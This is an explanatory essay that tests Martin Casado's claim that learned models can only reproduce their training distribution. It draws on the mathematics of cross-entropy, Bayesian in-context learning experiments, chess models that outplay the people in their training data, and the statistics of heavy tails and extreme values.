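# Distribution in, distribution out: can learned models predict a heavy-tailed, nonlinear, fractal world?

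## What does "distribution in, distribution out" claim?

"Distribution in, distribution out" is a claim about machine learning models, which acquire their behaviour from data instead of written instructions. It holds that a model can only reproduce the distribution of its training data, meaning the patterns in the data in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. The venture investor Martin Casado put the claim in those words in 2024. He also argued that reality is so full of exceptions, so hard to calculate and so detailed at every scale that no dataset could prepare a model for what comes next. If he is right, learned models are limited in what they can do in science, forecasting and practical work, and more data of the same kind will not remove that limit.

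### Training, distributions and what lies outside them

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For a fair die, each face has a probability of one sixth. The distribution for photographs of pets is too large to write down, but the idea is the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that learning algorithms often estimate a distribution from a sample and then use it to handle new examples.

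Take a program that has to tell cats from dogs. Its developers collect ten thousand labelled photographs. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different photographs occur in the source they drew on: terriers often, greyhounds seldom, sofas more than snow. For each photograph the model produces a probability that the animal is a dog, and a formula called the loss converts the error into a number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the animal is a dog and the model gave "dog" 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in many small steps so that the average loss falls. In symbols, the developers look for the parameters θ that minimise

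E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)],

where x is a photograph, y its correct label, f_θ the model, ℓ the loss and E the average over a distribution of cases. Which distribution? *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out the awkward part: developers want a low loss on the cases the model will meet in use, but they only have a sample from the training distribution.

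Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not in the training data. A new photograph from the same source as the training data is in distribution, although the training sample may have gaps, such as the missing breeds in an example from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). An input is out of distribution if the training distribution gives it very low or zero probability. An X-ray of a dog, for example, lies outside the distribution's support, which is the set of cases with any probability at all. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls it obviously impossible for any model to generalise when the cases it meets in use bear no resemblance to those in training. The slogan is therefore trivially true in one sense, and the dispute is over how much resemblance is enough, and of what kind.

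Language models learn in the same way, except that the "label" is the next piece of text. It is much harder to tell which inputs are out of distribution for them, because their training data include much of what people have put online. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a model only on simple machine-written stories without typos, then testing it on stories with typos inserted, which were clearly out of distribution for that model.

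### The argument

Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but he came to the subject from physics simulation. According to a University of California profile, he worked on atmospheric modelling and simulation codes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory before he earned his doctorate at Stanford and sold his networking company. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, credits him with a "winning crusade" against a California AI safety bill that year.

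He set out his view at length while the bill was still pending, in *AI Safety Regulations*, a 28 June 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, had meant to talk mainly about regulation, but they spent the first hour on what AI models can and cannot do because that turned out to be where they disagreed.

Casado used the phrase to answer a question from Labenz about biology. Labenz had described Evo, a model trained to predict the next letter in the DNA of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. When its developers altered a gene, a sharp drop in the model's confidence in the letters that followed suggested that the gene was essential to the organism. Nobody had trained the model to find essential genes. Labenz asked why such models should not come to learn things that people do not know, and generalise beyond their training set. Casado answered that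 the simplest explanation, the "Occam's razor", was "distribution in, distribution out". His argument, which he made over the next half hour, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model learns the structure of its data and no more. Casado cited a paper in which models did better on text that an ordinary file-compression program could shrink well, which suggested to him that structure in the text was all they used. He also described the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a machine for averaging over examples ("kernel smoothing"), whose errors grow where examples are rare.

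2. Text records human abstractions, which are simpler than the world. "Tree" is a useful word, but one could as well divide a forest into branches, cells or whole aspen groves that share one root system, and the word also covers toys and cartoons. People spent thousands of years cutting the world up into such concepts. A model that finds regularities in the resulting text has found regularities that people put there, and no one can get the world back out of the description.

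3. The world itself is heavy-tailed, nonlinear and fractal. By "heavy-tailed" Casado meant that once you strike out the repetitions, most of what remains is exceptions, as with the queries people type into a search engine. (Statisticians would call this a long tail, and keep "heavy-tailed" for quantities whose extreme values are unusually common.) By "nonlinear" he meant that one cannot compute very far ahead, and by "fractal" that the world has the same statistical properties at whatever scale one looks, so that a cell can fill a lifetime of study just as a planet can.

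4. Therefore there is "no distribution of data that we know of that's not the universe" from which a model could learn to predict the universe.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Premise 2 concerns only text, so it does not apply to a model trained on DNA, satellite images or particle tracks. More seriously, premises 1 and 3 could both be true and the conclusion false, if the structure in a small part of the world also holds in the rest. Physics has depended on that for centuries. Casado would need a further premise, that what a model learns from one region of a heavy-tailed, nonlinear, fractal world does not carry over to the next. He did not quite assert this, and his own exceptions count against it.

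### The exceptions

Casado readily allowed several exceptions. The first covers domains with fixed rules, which he called axiomatic, such as arithmetic, chess and other games. A computer can generate its own practice material in these domains because the rules limit what can happen and the problem becomes one of search. He expected machines to be much better than people at them.

He also exempted specialised scientific fields. When Labenz predicted that large biological models would soon capture interactions between genes and proteins that no one could simulate, and that researchers would find medicines by experimenting on the models, Casado said he fully expected it. He saw this as the next step in an old practice, in which engineers measured how materials behave under heat and pressure, put the measurements into a program and simulated car crashes that had never happened. He doubted only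 that a model good at biology could also play chess or fly an aeroplane, and that any model could follow a chaotic system for long. He proposed a specific test of whether a model could follow such a system.

He added that some systems behave so regularly that one can extend the pattern past the data. He conceded that good results there would count as out of distribution, "quote, unquote".

Finally, he allowed that models produce new outputs within their limits. Averaging between known examples gives points that were not among them. So does Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence, which in his account is what happens when a model reads a prompt. He credited the idea to work by Vishal Misra of Columbia University. A small calculation shows how much room it leaves. Suppose that nine tenths of a model's training documents are English and one tenth French, and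 that a certain opening phrase begins one in a hundred of the French documents but only one in a hundred thousand of the English ones. Before the prompt, the probability of French is 0.1. After a prompt with that phrase it is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99.

A model that copied its training distribution perfectly would therefore write French on request, even though the "average" document is English. Casado's remark that language models do what the average person would do next is fair only if one adds "given this prompt". A long and unusual prompt may match no document in the training data. In that case, the frequencies in the data no longer determine the output, which depends instead on how the model generalizes.

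These concessions change the meaning of premise 1. Suppose the training data record how far a dropped ball falls in anything up to three seconds. A model that averages over the nearest examples will answer about 44 metres for a fall of five seconds, because that is the longest fall in its data. A model that has learned the rule (distance in metres = 4.9 × the square of the time in seconds, ignoring air resistance) will answer 122.5 metres, a figure that appears nowhere in the data. Both have learned "the structure of the data". If structure means frequencies, premise 1 is a severe restriction, but the scientific exceptions contradict it. If structure includes laws, the exceptions fit, but "distribution out" no longer means that the output resembles the input. Casado switched between these two meanings without saying so. Both meanings still allow a claim about generality, that one model may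 master one well-behaved domain but no model will cope with whatever the world produces next.

### By what measure?

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, answered Casado later in 2024 in the episode *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, and asked how similarity should be measured. Almost any two-sentence prompt is a string of words that no one has typed before, so if novelty means a new string, chatbots go out of distribution constantly. Casado would presumably reply that the new string lies close to old ones, but he would have to say in what respect, because even a trillion essays are a tiny fraction of the essays one could write. Shapira had asked GPT-4 to invent a kind of tree that belongs to music, and it proposed a "Harmonic Growth Tree", in which a main harmony branches into others. He searched for the term and found no earlier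 use. One can always say afterwards that trees, harmony and metaphor were all in the data. Unless someone fixes the measure beforehand, any success can be relabelled "in distribution" and any failure "out", so no result could count against the theory.

The technical literature supports this objection. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal say that researchers use the term ambiguously, and they distinguish four kinds of data it is used to describe. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives an example in which a moderate change to the brightness of images lowered a model's accuracy by about 13%, but the model still classified more than 80% of them correctly. It is unclear whether such images should count as out of distribution. The paper concludes that, strictly, only the training data are unambiguously in distribution.

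In materials science, tests labeled out of distribution can consist mostly of cases that resemble the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that count as out of distribution by the field's usual criteria. Some of them, for instance, removed every compound of one chemical element from the training data and then had the model predict the energies of those compounds. In the single-element tests on one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the elements, and a much simpler method did so for 68%. These scores are weaker evidence against Casado than they appear, because when Li and colleagues mapped the materials by the features the models used, most of the test compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. The failures, with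 hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen among the worst, came mainly where the test compounds lay outside those regions, and there extra training data helped little or did harm. So the label was wrong, as Shapira would expect, and the better measure showed something like Casado's limit.

For language, too, one can fix a measure in advance. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, convert each passage into a list of numbers, φ, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output y is then its distance from the nearest document d in the whole training corpus:

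min over d of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))).

Davydov and colleagues calibrate the similarity score against human writing from outside the corpus, so that a score of 1 means "as close to the corpus as new human text is". SmolLM, a family of small models, scored about 1 when continuing passages written by people. When the models had no passage to continue, their text was closer to the corpus. Nonsense is also far from everything in the corpus, a weakness of the measure that the researchers acknowledge, so they counted only correct answers in tests of mathematics and factual questions.

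Shapira went too far in saying that Casado's view yields no predictions, since Casado did make predictions about simulation, cars and software agents. Shapira himself declined to forecast how far the next model would get from its data, because nobody knew, and he granted that AI systems do better when a task looks like their training data. His complaint has more force against the exceptions to Casado's view, which are hard to test because Casado moved their boundary when questioned. In a later exchange on Twitter, Casado divided problems into search, where the starting position, the rules and the end state are all exact, and simulation, where they are physical. Shapira brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules and yet behave unpredictably. Casado first said it was different because it has no end state. When Shapira supplied one, Casado replied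 that we at least know all the rules in the Game of Life, which is not so in physics.

### Acting without simulating

Labenz objected to the conclusion, saying that neither he nor humanity simulates the universe. People look at their surroundings, recall what they have just done and choose a next step, he argued, and how well they do over a lifetime is the sum of how good those choices were. An AI system that chose its steps as well as a person, or better, would be powerful without predicting anything "irreducibly complex". Casado replied that any action in the physical world requires simulating that world, since one has to account for the weather or a thrown rock. Anything else, he said, takes place in language, where he saw no sign that models would be good at new things.

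The first half of that reply is weak, because a person can duck a rock with only a very rough idea of where it is going. Shapira made the same point about the air in his house, which moves chaotically but does not stop him from walking to the kitchen. He added that the universe has simple laws and much order, which is why people could predict the planets long before they could predict the weather. If a coarse model is enough for people, it may also be enough for a machine, even if no one can compute the fine detail.

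The second half is more serious. Asked what people do that models cannot, Casado gave a specific answer, that people look at the world and form the concepts in the first place. Labenz conceded in his introduction that no very general system had yet developed a reliable model of the world. But he was describing the systems of mid-2024, which isn't enough to establish a limit in principle.

### Three versions of the claim

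Since the slogan covers several claims of very different strength, it is best to separate them and to say what would count against each.

The weak version is that a model becomes less accurate as test cases get farther from its training data, with distance defined by a measure chosen beforehand. Shapira accepts this much. It would count against this version if accuracy stayed the same no matter how far the test cases were from the data.

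The middle version is closest to what Casado defended once he had made his exceptions. On this version, models can interpolate, update on a prompt and search under known rules, and within a narrow field they can learn regularities that extend past the data. Their skill in one domain does not carry over to another, and they cannot reliably handle cases outside the support of their training distribution where none of these abilities applies: an extreme larger than any on record in a system that cannot be extrapolated simply, a chaotic system of a kind they were not trained on, or a concept that nobody has written down. Repeated success on such cases would refute this version, provided the measure of "outside" was stated in advance and simple methods failed on the same cases.

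The strong version takes the argument's conclusion literally, that no data short of the world itself will yield a model that predicts the world. If "predicts the world" means predicting every detail, this is true of every person and every computer, so it isn't a limit specific to learning from data. To be worth testing, the claim has to mean that in heavy-tailed, nonlinear or fractal domains, a learned model will fail to predict even the features that matter to people once events go beyond those in the data. A single well-documented counterexample is enough to refute a claim that general.

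## Does training make a model copy its data's distribution?

Training does make a model copy its data's distribution in one precise sense. The loss from the previous section is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those in the data. This is much of why Casado's slogan is plausible, but the result is narrower than the slogan.

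### The best possible model

Suppose that outcomes x occur with probabilities p(x) and that a model gives them probabilities q(x). The model's average loss is the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)).

The first sum is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are. It does not depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p.

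If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A model that gives heads 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and the difference of 0.082 is the KL divergence. An overconfident model that gives heads 0.99 has a higher loss still, 1.389. Training therefore pushes the model toward the coin's actual odds rather than toward betting everything on the more common side.

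The same holds for language models, separately for each prompt. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) describe a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token (a word or part of one). In the ideal case, each row matches how often each token follows that prompt in the training text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table has 50,000^8,000 rows. No model can store it, and no corpus can fill more than a tiny fraction of it. A language model's predictions for long prompts are therefore almost all approximations, which the proof doesn't cover.

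Even the best efficiently computable model need not copy its data's distribution. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, considers data from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. With a 128-bit seed and a 1,000-bit output, at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000 possible strings can occur. Fortnow proves that if an efficiently computable model fits such data at least as well as the uniform distribution does, the model must be almost uniform. Otherwise, its probabilities would provide an efficient test for distinguishing the generator's output from random strings. The best efficient model therefore gives nearly all its probability to strings the generator never produces. This is a limit on learning, but not the one described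 by "distribution in, distribution out", because the model's distribution is far broader than the data's.

### Cases that never occur in the data

For a model that predicts y from x, the average loss is

Σ p(x) [H(p(y|x)) + KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x))].

An input with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, whatever the model outputs for it. The proof therefore determines the best model's output only for inputs with p(x) > 0.

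Suppose the data are points on the line y = x, and every x is a whole number. The curve y = x + sin(πx) also passes through every point, because sin(πx) is zero at whole numbers. At x = 2.5, though, the line gives 2.5 and the curve gives 3.5. More points with whole-number x would never distinguish the two. Whether a model comes closer to the line or the curve depends on its architecture and training, for instance on whether the training procedure favours smooth functions.

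The formula also separates the distribution of inputs, p(x), from the rule that links input to output, p(y|x), which the slogan treats as one thing. The input distribution determines how much an error at each input counts. A model that has learned the rule can be right about inputs absent from its training data, such as a ball that falls for five seconds when the data stop at three. But a model can also fit the data equally well without having learned the rule.

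Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, ran an experiment that shows both outcomes. They used hidden Markov models, systems that move by chance among hidden states (here five) and emit a visible symbol at each step. Given a system's transition and emission probabilities, a standard recursion computes the exact probability of each possible next symbol. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of 20 steps, each from a newly drawn system, and then tested it on sequences of up to 50 steps, whose lengths went beyond the support of the training distribution. They compared the uncertainty in the model's predictions with the uncertainty in the exact answer, measuring both in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). The average error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50, nearly 400 times as large but still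 small.

A variant of the model had no attention step in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50, compared with 2.32 bits for a uniform guess among the five symbols. Both models had closely matched the training distribution, so the difference outside it came from the architecture.

### Is a transformer a kernel smoother?

Casado had a reason for expecting the worse outcome, which was that transformers only average over examples. A kernel smoother estimates the answer for a new input x by averaging the known answers y_i, with more weight for inputs x_i that are near x:

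f(x) = Σ K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ K(x, x_i).

Here K, the kernel, is a function that is large when its two arguments are close. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in its text. For each position it computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at the current position is

Σ exp(q·k_i/√d) v_i / Σ exp(q·k_i/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. With exp(q·k_i/√d) as the kernel, the two formulas are the same. Casado is therefore right about a single attention step, and a serious limit comes with it. An average with positive weights can't leave the range of the values that go into it, which is why the smoother in the ball example never gets past 44 metres.

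But attention sums over the tokens in the prompt, whereas a kernel smoother of the kind Casado had in mind averages over training examples. The training data affect attention through the learned functions that produce the queries, keys and values, and that determine what counts as "near". Two words can be close because they rhyme or because both are subjects of a verb. After each attention step, a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to the result and passes its output to another layer. A layer that computes something like a square can take the next value outside the range of the inputs.

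Agarwal and colleagues measured what attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to a transformer. They gave the model pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, then asked for the output of the next input. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. Attention mostly retrieved the relevant information, while the feed-forward layers did most of the numerical computation. A network of equal size without attention failed the task, so neither part is enough on its own.

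Dalal and Misra (2024) also assume averaging, supposing that a prompt halfway between two others in the model's internal coordinates yields the average of their two distributions. This would let one estimate the response to any new prompt from familiar ones. The output stage of real language models instead turns internal scores z into probabilities proportional to e^z, so the point halfway between two final internal states yields the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two possible words, and one state gives the first word a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.5. The average is 0.745, but the model gives that word a probability of about 0.91.

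### Do models only interpolate?

A common variant of the slogan is that models interpolate between examples and cannot extrapolate. Interpolation usually means prediction inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation means prediction outside it. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a line, it is the segment from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

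When data has many dimensions, almost every new example falls outside the hull of the known ones. Suppose 1,000 known examples each consist of 784 independent measurements, as many as there are pixels in a small 28-by-28 image. On any one measurement, a new example has a probability of 999/1,001 of falling between the smallest and largest known values. The probability that it does so on all 784 is about a fifth. Even then it may lie outside the hull, which is much smaller than the box these ranges form.

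*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies outside the convex hull of the examples unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples. A standard photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, has 150,528 dimensions. Even points along a single curve need an exponentially growing sample if the curve bends through many dimensions, so it would not help if photographs varied in only a few underlying ways.

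Replacing the pixels with features that a trained network extracts from them still leaves most test images outside the hull of the training images, unless only a few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues picked features at random from a set of 512 and found that about 90% of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull with ten features, but only about 1% did with 30. Interpolation usually means predicting inside this hull. By that definition, image classifiers that work well are extrapolating nearly all the time, and the claim that models only interpolate is false.

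This weakens Casado's claim less than it might seem, because a new photograph of a terrier on a sofa can lie outside the hull and still come from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the source has not changed. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extent of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". A point can also lie well inside the hull without the data determining its answer, as x = 2.5 does in the example with whole numbers. The hull is therefore a bad measure of how hard a case is, and anyone who says that models only interpolate needs to name a better one.

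### Prompts as evidence

The Bayesian view of prompts that Casado borrowed is set out in full by Dalal and Misra, with prior probabilities that come from the training data. In their main example, the training text nearly always uses label A and hardly ever label B, and the prompt contains n examples that use B. If training counts as 0.3 earlier sightings of A and 0.01 of B, the probability of B after n examples is

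(0.01 + n) / (0.31 + n).

The probability starts at 0.032, jumps to 0.771 after one example and reaches 0.909 after three. If training carries ten times the weight, with the same proportions, three examples raise the probability only to 0.508. So the response depends both on the frequencies in the data and on how heavily the model weights them. Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models adopt new labels faster because these models give less weight to any one pair of labels. Dalal and Misra chose the numbers above as an illustration and did not measure them in a model.

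They also gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, four examples of a private query language for cricket statistics that was not in its training data. The model correctly translated a fifth question, about the highest total by a losing team. When they replaced the only example about a losing team's total, the model wrote a query about losing the toss instead. They see this as the origin of "hallucinations", the confident errors of language models. But the prompt no longer contained the right keyword, so a person would have had to guess too.

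The experiments with known answers are better evidence. Agarwal and colleagues extend the coin result to a whole family of tasks. Let θ stand for the unknown task, such as one particular matching, and c for the examples in the prompt. The model with the lowest average loss is then

q(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ,

which is the correct Bayesian prediction. It weighs every possible task by its probability given the examples. In the matching task, once 16 of the 20 outputs are known, the four that remain should each get a quarter. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct uncertainty on average, over 2,000 new matchings. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings, so it could not have memorised them. A model that reproduces a distribution over tasks has in effect learned a method for working out a task from examples, and the word "copy" hides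 this.

Perfect Bayesian updating has a limit, because a possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the training tasks are y = x and y = 2x, each with some noise, and the prompt shows points near y = 3x. An ideal Bayesian with that prior will settle on y = 2x. If transformers always updated this way, they would have the limit Casado describes. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) tested this by varying the number of regression tasks in training while holding the total number of examples fixed. With few tasks, the transformer matched the Bayesian answer for its training tasks and could not solve new ones. Above a certain number, it departed from that answer and could solve new tasks, so its ability to generalise depended on copying the training distribution imperfectly. The new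 tasks were still regressions, however, like those in training.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether transformers can also choose between kinds of rule. Each sequence showed pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. Half the time the rule was a rotation, which adds the same constant to every number and wraps round at 16, and half the time it was an arbitrary matching. Three pairs that fit a rotation have a probability of 1/16 if the rule is a rotation and 1/(16 × 15 × 14) if it is arbitrary. The odds are 210 to 1 in favour of a rotation, which is a probability of 0.995.

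A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct uncertainty, and one with 25 million came within 0.008. The researchers then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols that changed with every sequence, and gave the key at the start of each one. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a model more than a hundred times as large was still off by 1.17. The error was only 0.009 when the arbitrary symbols stayed the same throughout training. Changing the symbols also didn't raise the error when the rule needed no arithmetic, as when the inputs form pairs that swap places. The models had therefore learned the arithmetic in a form tied to particular symbols.

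The small transformers also failed on rules of the form y = ax + b (with wrap-around at 17), even when they were nine times larger. Dalal and colleagues did not try all the training aids that had helped with rotations, so such rules may still be learnable. The failure occurred on cases from the training distribution, so it shows that a model can fail to match its data's distribution, which is a different weakness from being unable to go beyond it. The clearest failure outside the training distribution came when a model trained on ordinary numbers had to use changing symbols. Its error was 1.42 bits, even though it had learned the arithmetic and the prompt contained the key to the symbols.

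It is uncertain how far this carries over to commercial language models. Dalal and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the task with swapped pairs. All of them became less uncertain as examples accumulated, but their implied probabilities for the kind of rule were off by between 0.18 and 0.50 on average, compared with 0.004 for the purpose-trained transformer. The commercial models had no special training, and the researchers could see only part of their output probabilities. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found that openly available language models have a direction in their internal states that tracks uncertainty, as the small transformers do. When they removed it from one model, its updating did not worsen in proportion. They do not claim that language models compute exact Bayesian answers for ordinary text.

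Misra (2025) nevertheless concludes in *Language models* that a language model trained on pre-1915 physics would never derive Einstein's relativity, however much computing power it had, because it could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime. The example needs an earlier date, since Einstein had given up absolute time in 1905 and Minkowski had introduced spacetime by 1908. More importantly, the experiments measure how well a model chooses among rules that its trainers supplied, so they do not test whether it can propose a new kind of rule.

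### Better than the players

The proof about the lowest loss also doesn't account for changes that users can make to a model's probabilities before sampling from it. A common method is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

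Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this to produce chess models that outplay the people whose games they were trained on. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the moves of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1,500. The third did not outplay the people in its training data.

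For example, suppose that in some position each player finds the best move with probability 0.6 and makes each of two blunders with probability 0.2. A model that copies the players perfectly is right 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become proportional to 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model is right 82% of the time, and at T = 0.1 it almost always picks the best move. Lowering T works like a majority vote in which the players' separate mistakes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that at T = 1 the model can't outperform the best player if each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, because the model's expected result is then the average of the players' expected results.

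The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% fall for a trap and 40% avoid it, a low temperature makes the model play the wrong move every time. This may be why the third model did not improve. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, higher-rated players' moves varied less, so there was less scattered error to remove. For the first model, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that a low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

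A model can therefore surpass every one of its sources, even when its training data contain nothing better than their play. "Distribution in, distribution out" does not describe the output in this case, because the moves no longer occur in the same proportions as in the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a model can surpass its sources. A model can draw on different experts, each in their own field, and it can combine their knowledge if the data are varied enough and include examples of such combinations. The framework does not cover discovering skills that none of the sources had. Developers mostly seek those through training by reward, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

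## What are heavy tails, and why are rare events hard to learn?

The average loss weights each input by how often it occurs, so training does little to correct a model's errors on rare cases. Casado's claim that the universe is "heavy-tailed" implies that these cases matter a great deal, but it conflates two facts that make learning hard for different reasons. The first is that a few floods, financial losses or wars are so much larger than the rest that they dominate the total. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. The second is that search queries, words and road situations come in an enormous number of kinds, most of which hardly ever occur. Writers on business and machine learning, including Casado, often call this a long tail, although in statistics that term also describes sizes. Either can exist without the other. Earthquakes are one kind of event with wildly different sizes, while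 a city can have hundreds of rarely used parking rules that all carry the same small fine.

### Heavy-tailed sizes

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the difference with a class of 50 students. If their total height is surprisingly large, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers in total, one student probably has about a million.

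The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the more common the extremes. Doubling x always divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is finite only if α is above 2.

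When α = 1.1 and m = 1, the mean is 11, but 93% of events are smaller than that. The top fraction p of events accounts for p^((α−1)/α) of the total, so the top 1% account for about 66% of it and the top 0.01% for about 43%. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, the top 1% would account for less than 6%.

Now suppose that someone records 1,000 events and takes their average. The record has a 90% chance of containing none of the largest 0.01% of events, and records without them have an average of about 6.2, little more than half the true mean. The other 10% of records contain at least one of these events, whose mean size is about 48,000. A single event of that size adds 48 to the average. Collecting more data reduces the error very slowly. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average of n events shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−1/α)), which follows from a limit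 theorem that Wierman presents. For α = 1.1, halving the error takes 2,048 times as many events, compared with four times as many if the variance were finite.

### Taleb's case against point forecasts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb has turned this difficulty into a general argument about forecasting. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) was written in the first months of COVID-19, when research groups were publishing single estimates of how many people would die. It argues that such estimates are unscientific whether or not they turn out right. If α is 1 or less, the mean does not exist, so the average of past events does not converge to a fixed value. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier put pandemic deaths in this class. For α of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to gain as much reliability as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.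 As a rule of thumb, the paper treats any variable with α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo repeats these thresholds in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field.

Epidemics have heavy tails because cases multiply. A small error in the growth rate therefore becomes a large error in the total. If the accumulated growth r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, then P(e^r > x) = P(r > ln x) = x^(−λ). This is a power law, even though r itself has no heavy tail.

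They also think that forecasting yes-or-no questions instead doesn't help much. In the Pareto example, about one event in 2,000 exceeds 1,000, and a forecaster can estimate that probability fairly well. But the mean size of events above 1,000 is 11,000, and of those above 10,000 it is 110,000. A forecaster who gets the probability of a disaster right may still have little idea how large it will be.

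Taleb's argument applies directly to learned models trained on squared error, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean. It applies equally to people and physical simulations that try to estimate the same mean, so it doesn't show a limit specific to learning from data. It also doesn't apply to quantities such as the median, which is 1.9 in the Pareto example and can be estimated well from a few hundred events.

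Taleb and colleagues concede that "tail parameters extrapolate". If we know that the 1,000 events come from a Pareto distribution, the standard error of the best estimate of α is only about 0.035. That puts the mean roughly between 8 and 16, which is still imprecise but far better than the plain average. The improvement comes from assuming a shape for the tail that the data alone did not establish.

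### Extrapolating past the record

Extreme value theory justifies such an assumption for a wide range of distributions. The central limit theorem says that sums of many independent quantities with finite variance tend toward a bell curve, almost whatever the quantities are. A similar theorem covers what happens above a high threshold u. For most familiar distributions,

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

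which statisticians call the generalised Pareto distribution. Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and its exponent is α = 1/γ. If γ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if γ is negative there is a largest possible value. One fits σ and γ to the events above the threshold and then uses the formula for sizes that nobody has observed. The Netherlands sets its dykes by this kind of reasoning.

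Suppose that a river gauge has recorded the peak flow of 1,000 storms. Fifty of them exceeded 100 cubic metres per second, the record is about 160, and the best fit has σ = 10 and γ = 0.2. The formula gives the probability of a flow above 200 as 0.05 × 3^(−5), or about one storm in 4,900. We can therefore use the gauge's data to estimate a specific probability for floods larger than any observed, and to that extent Casado's conclusion is wrong.

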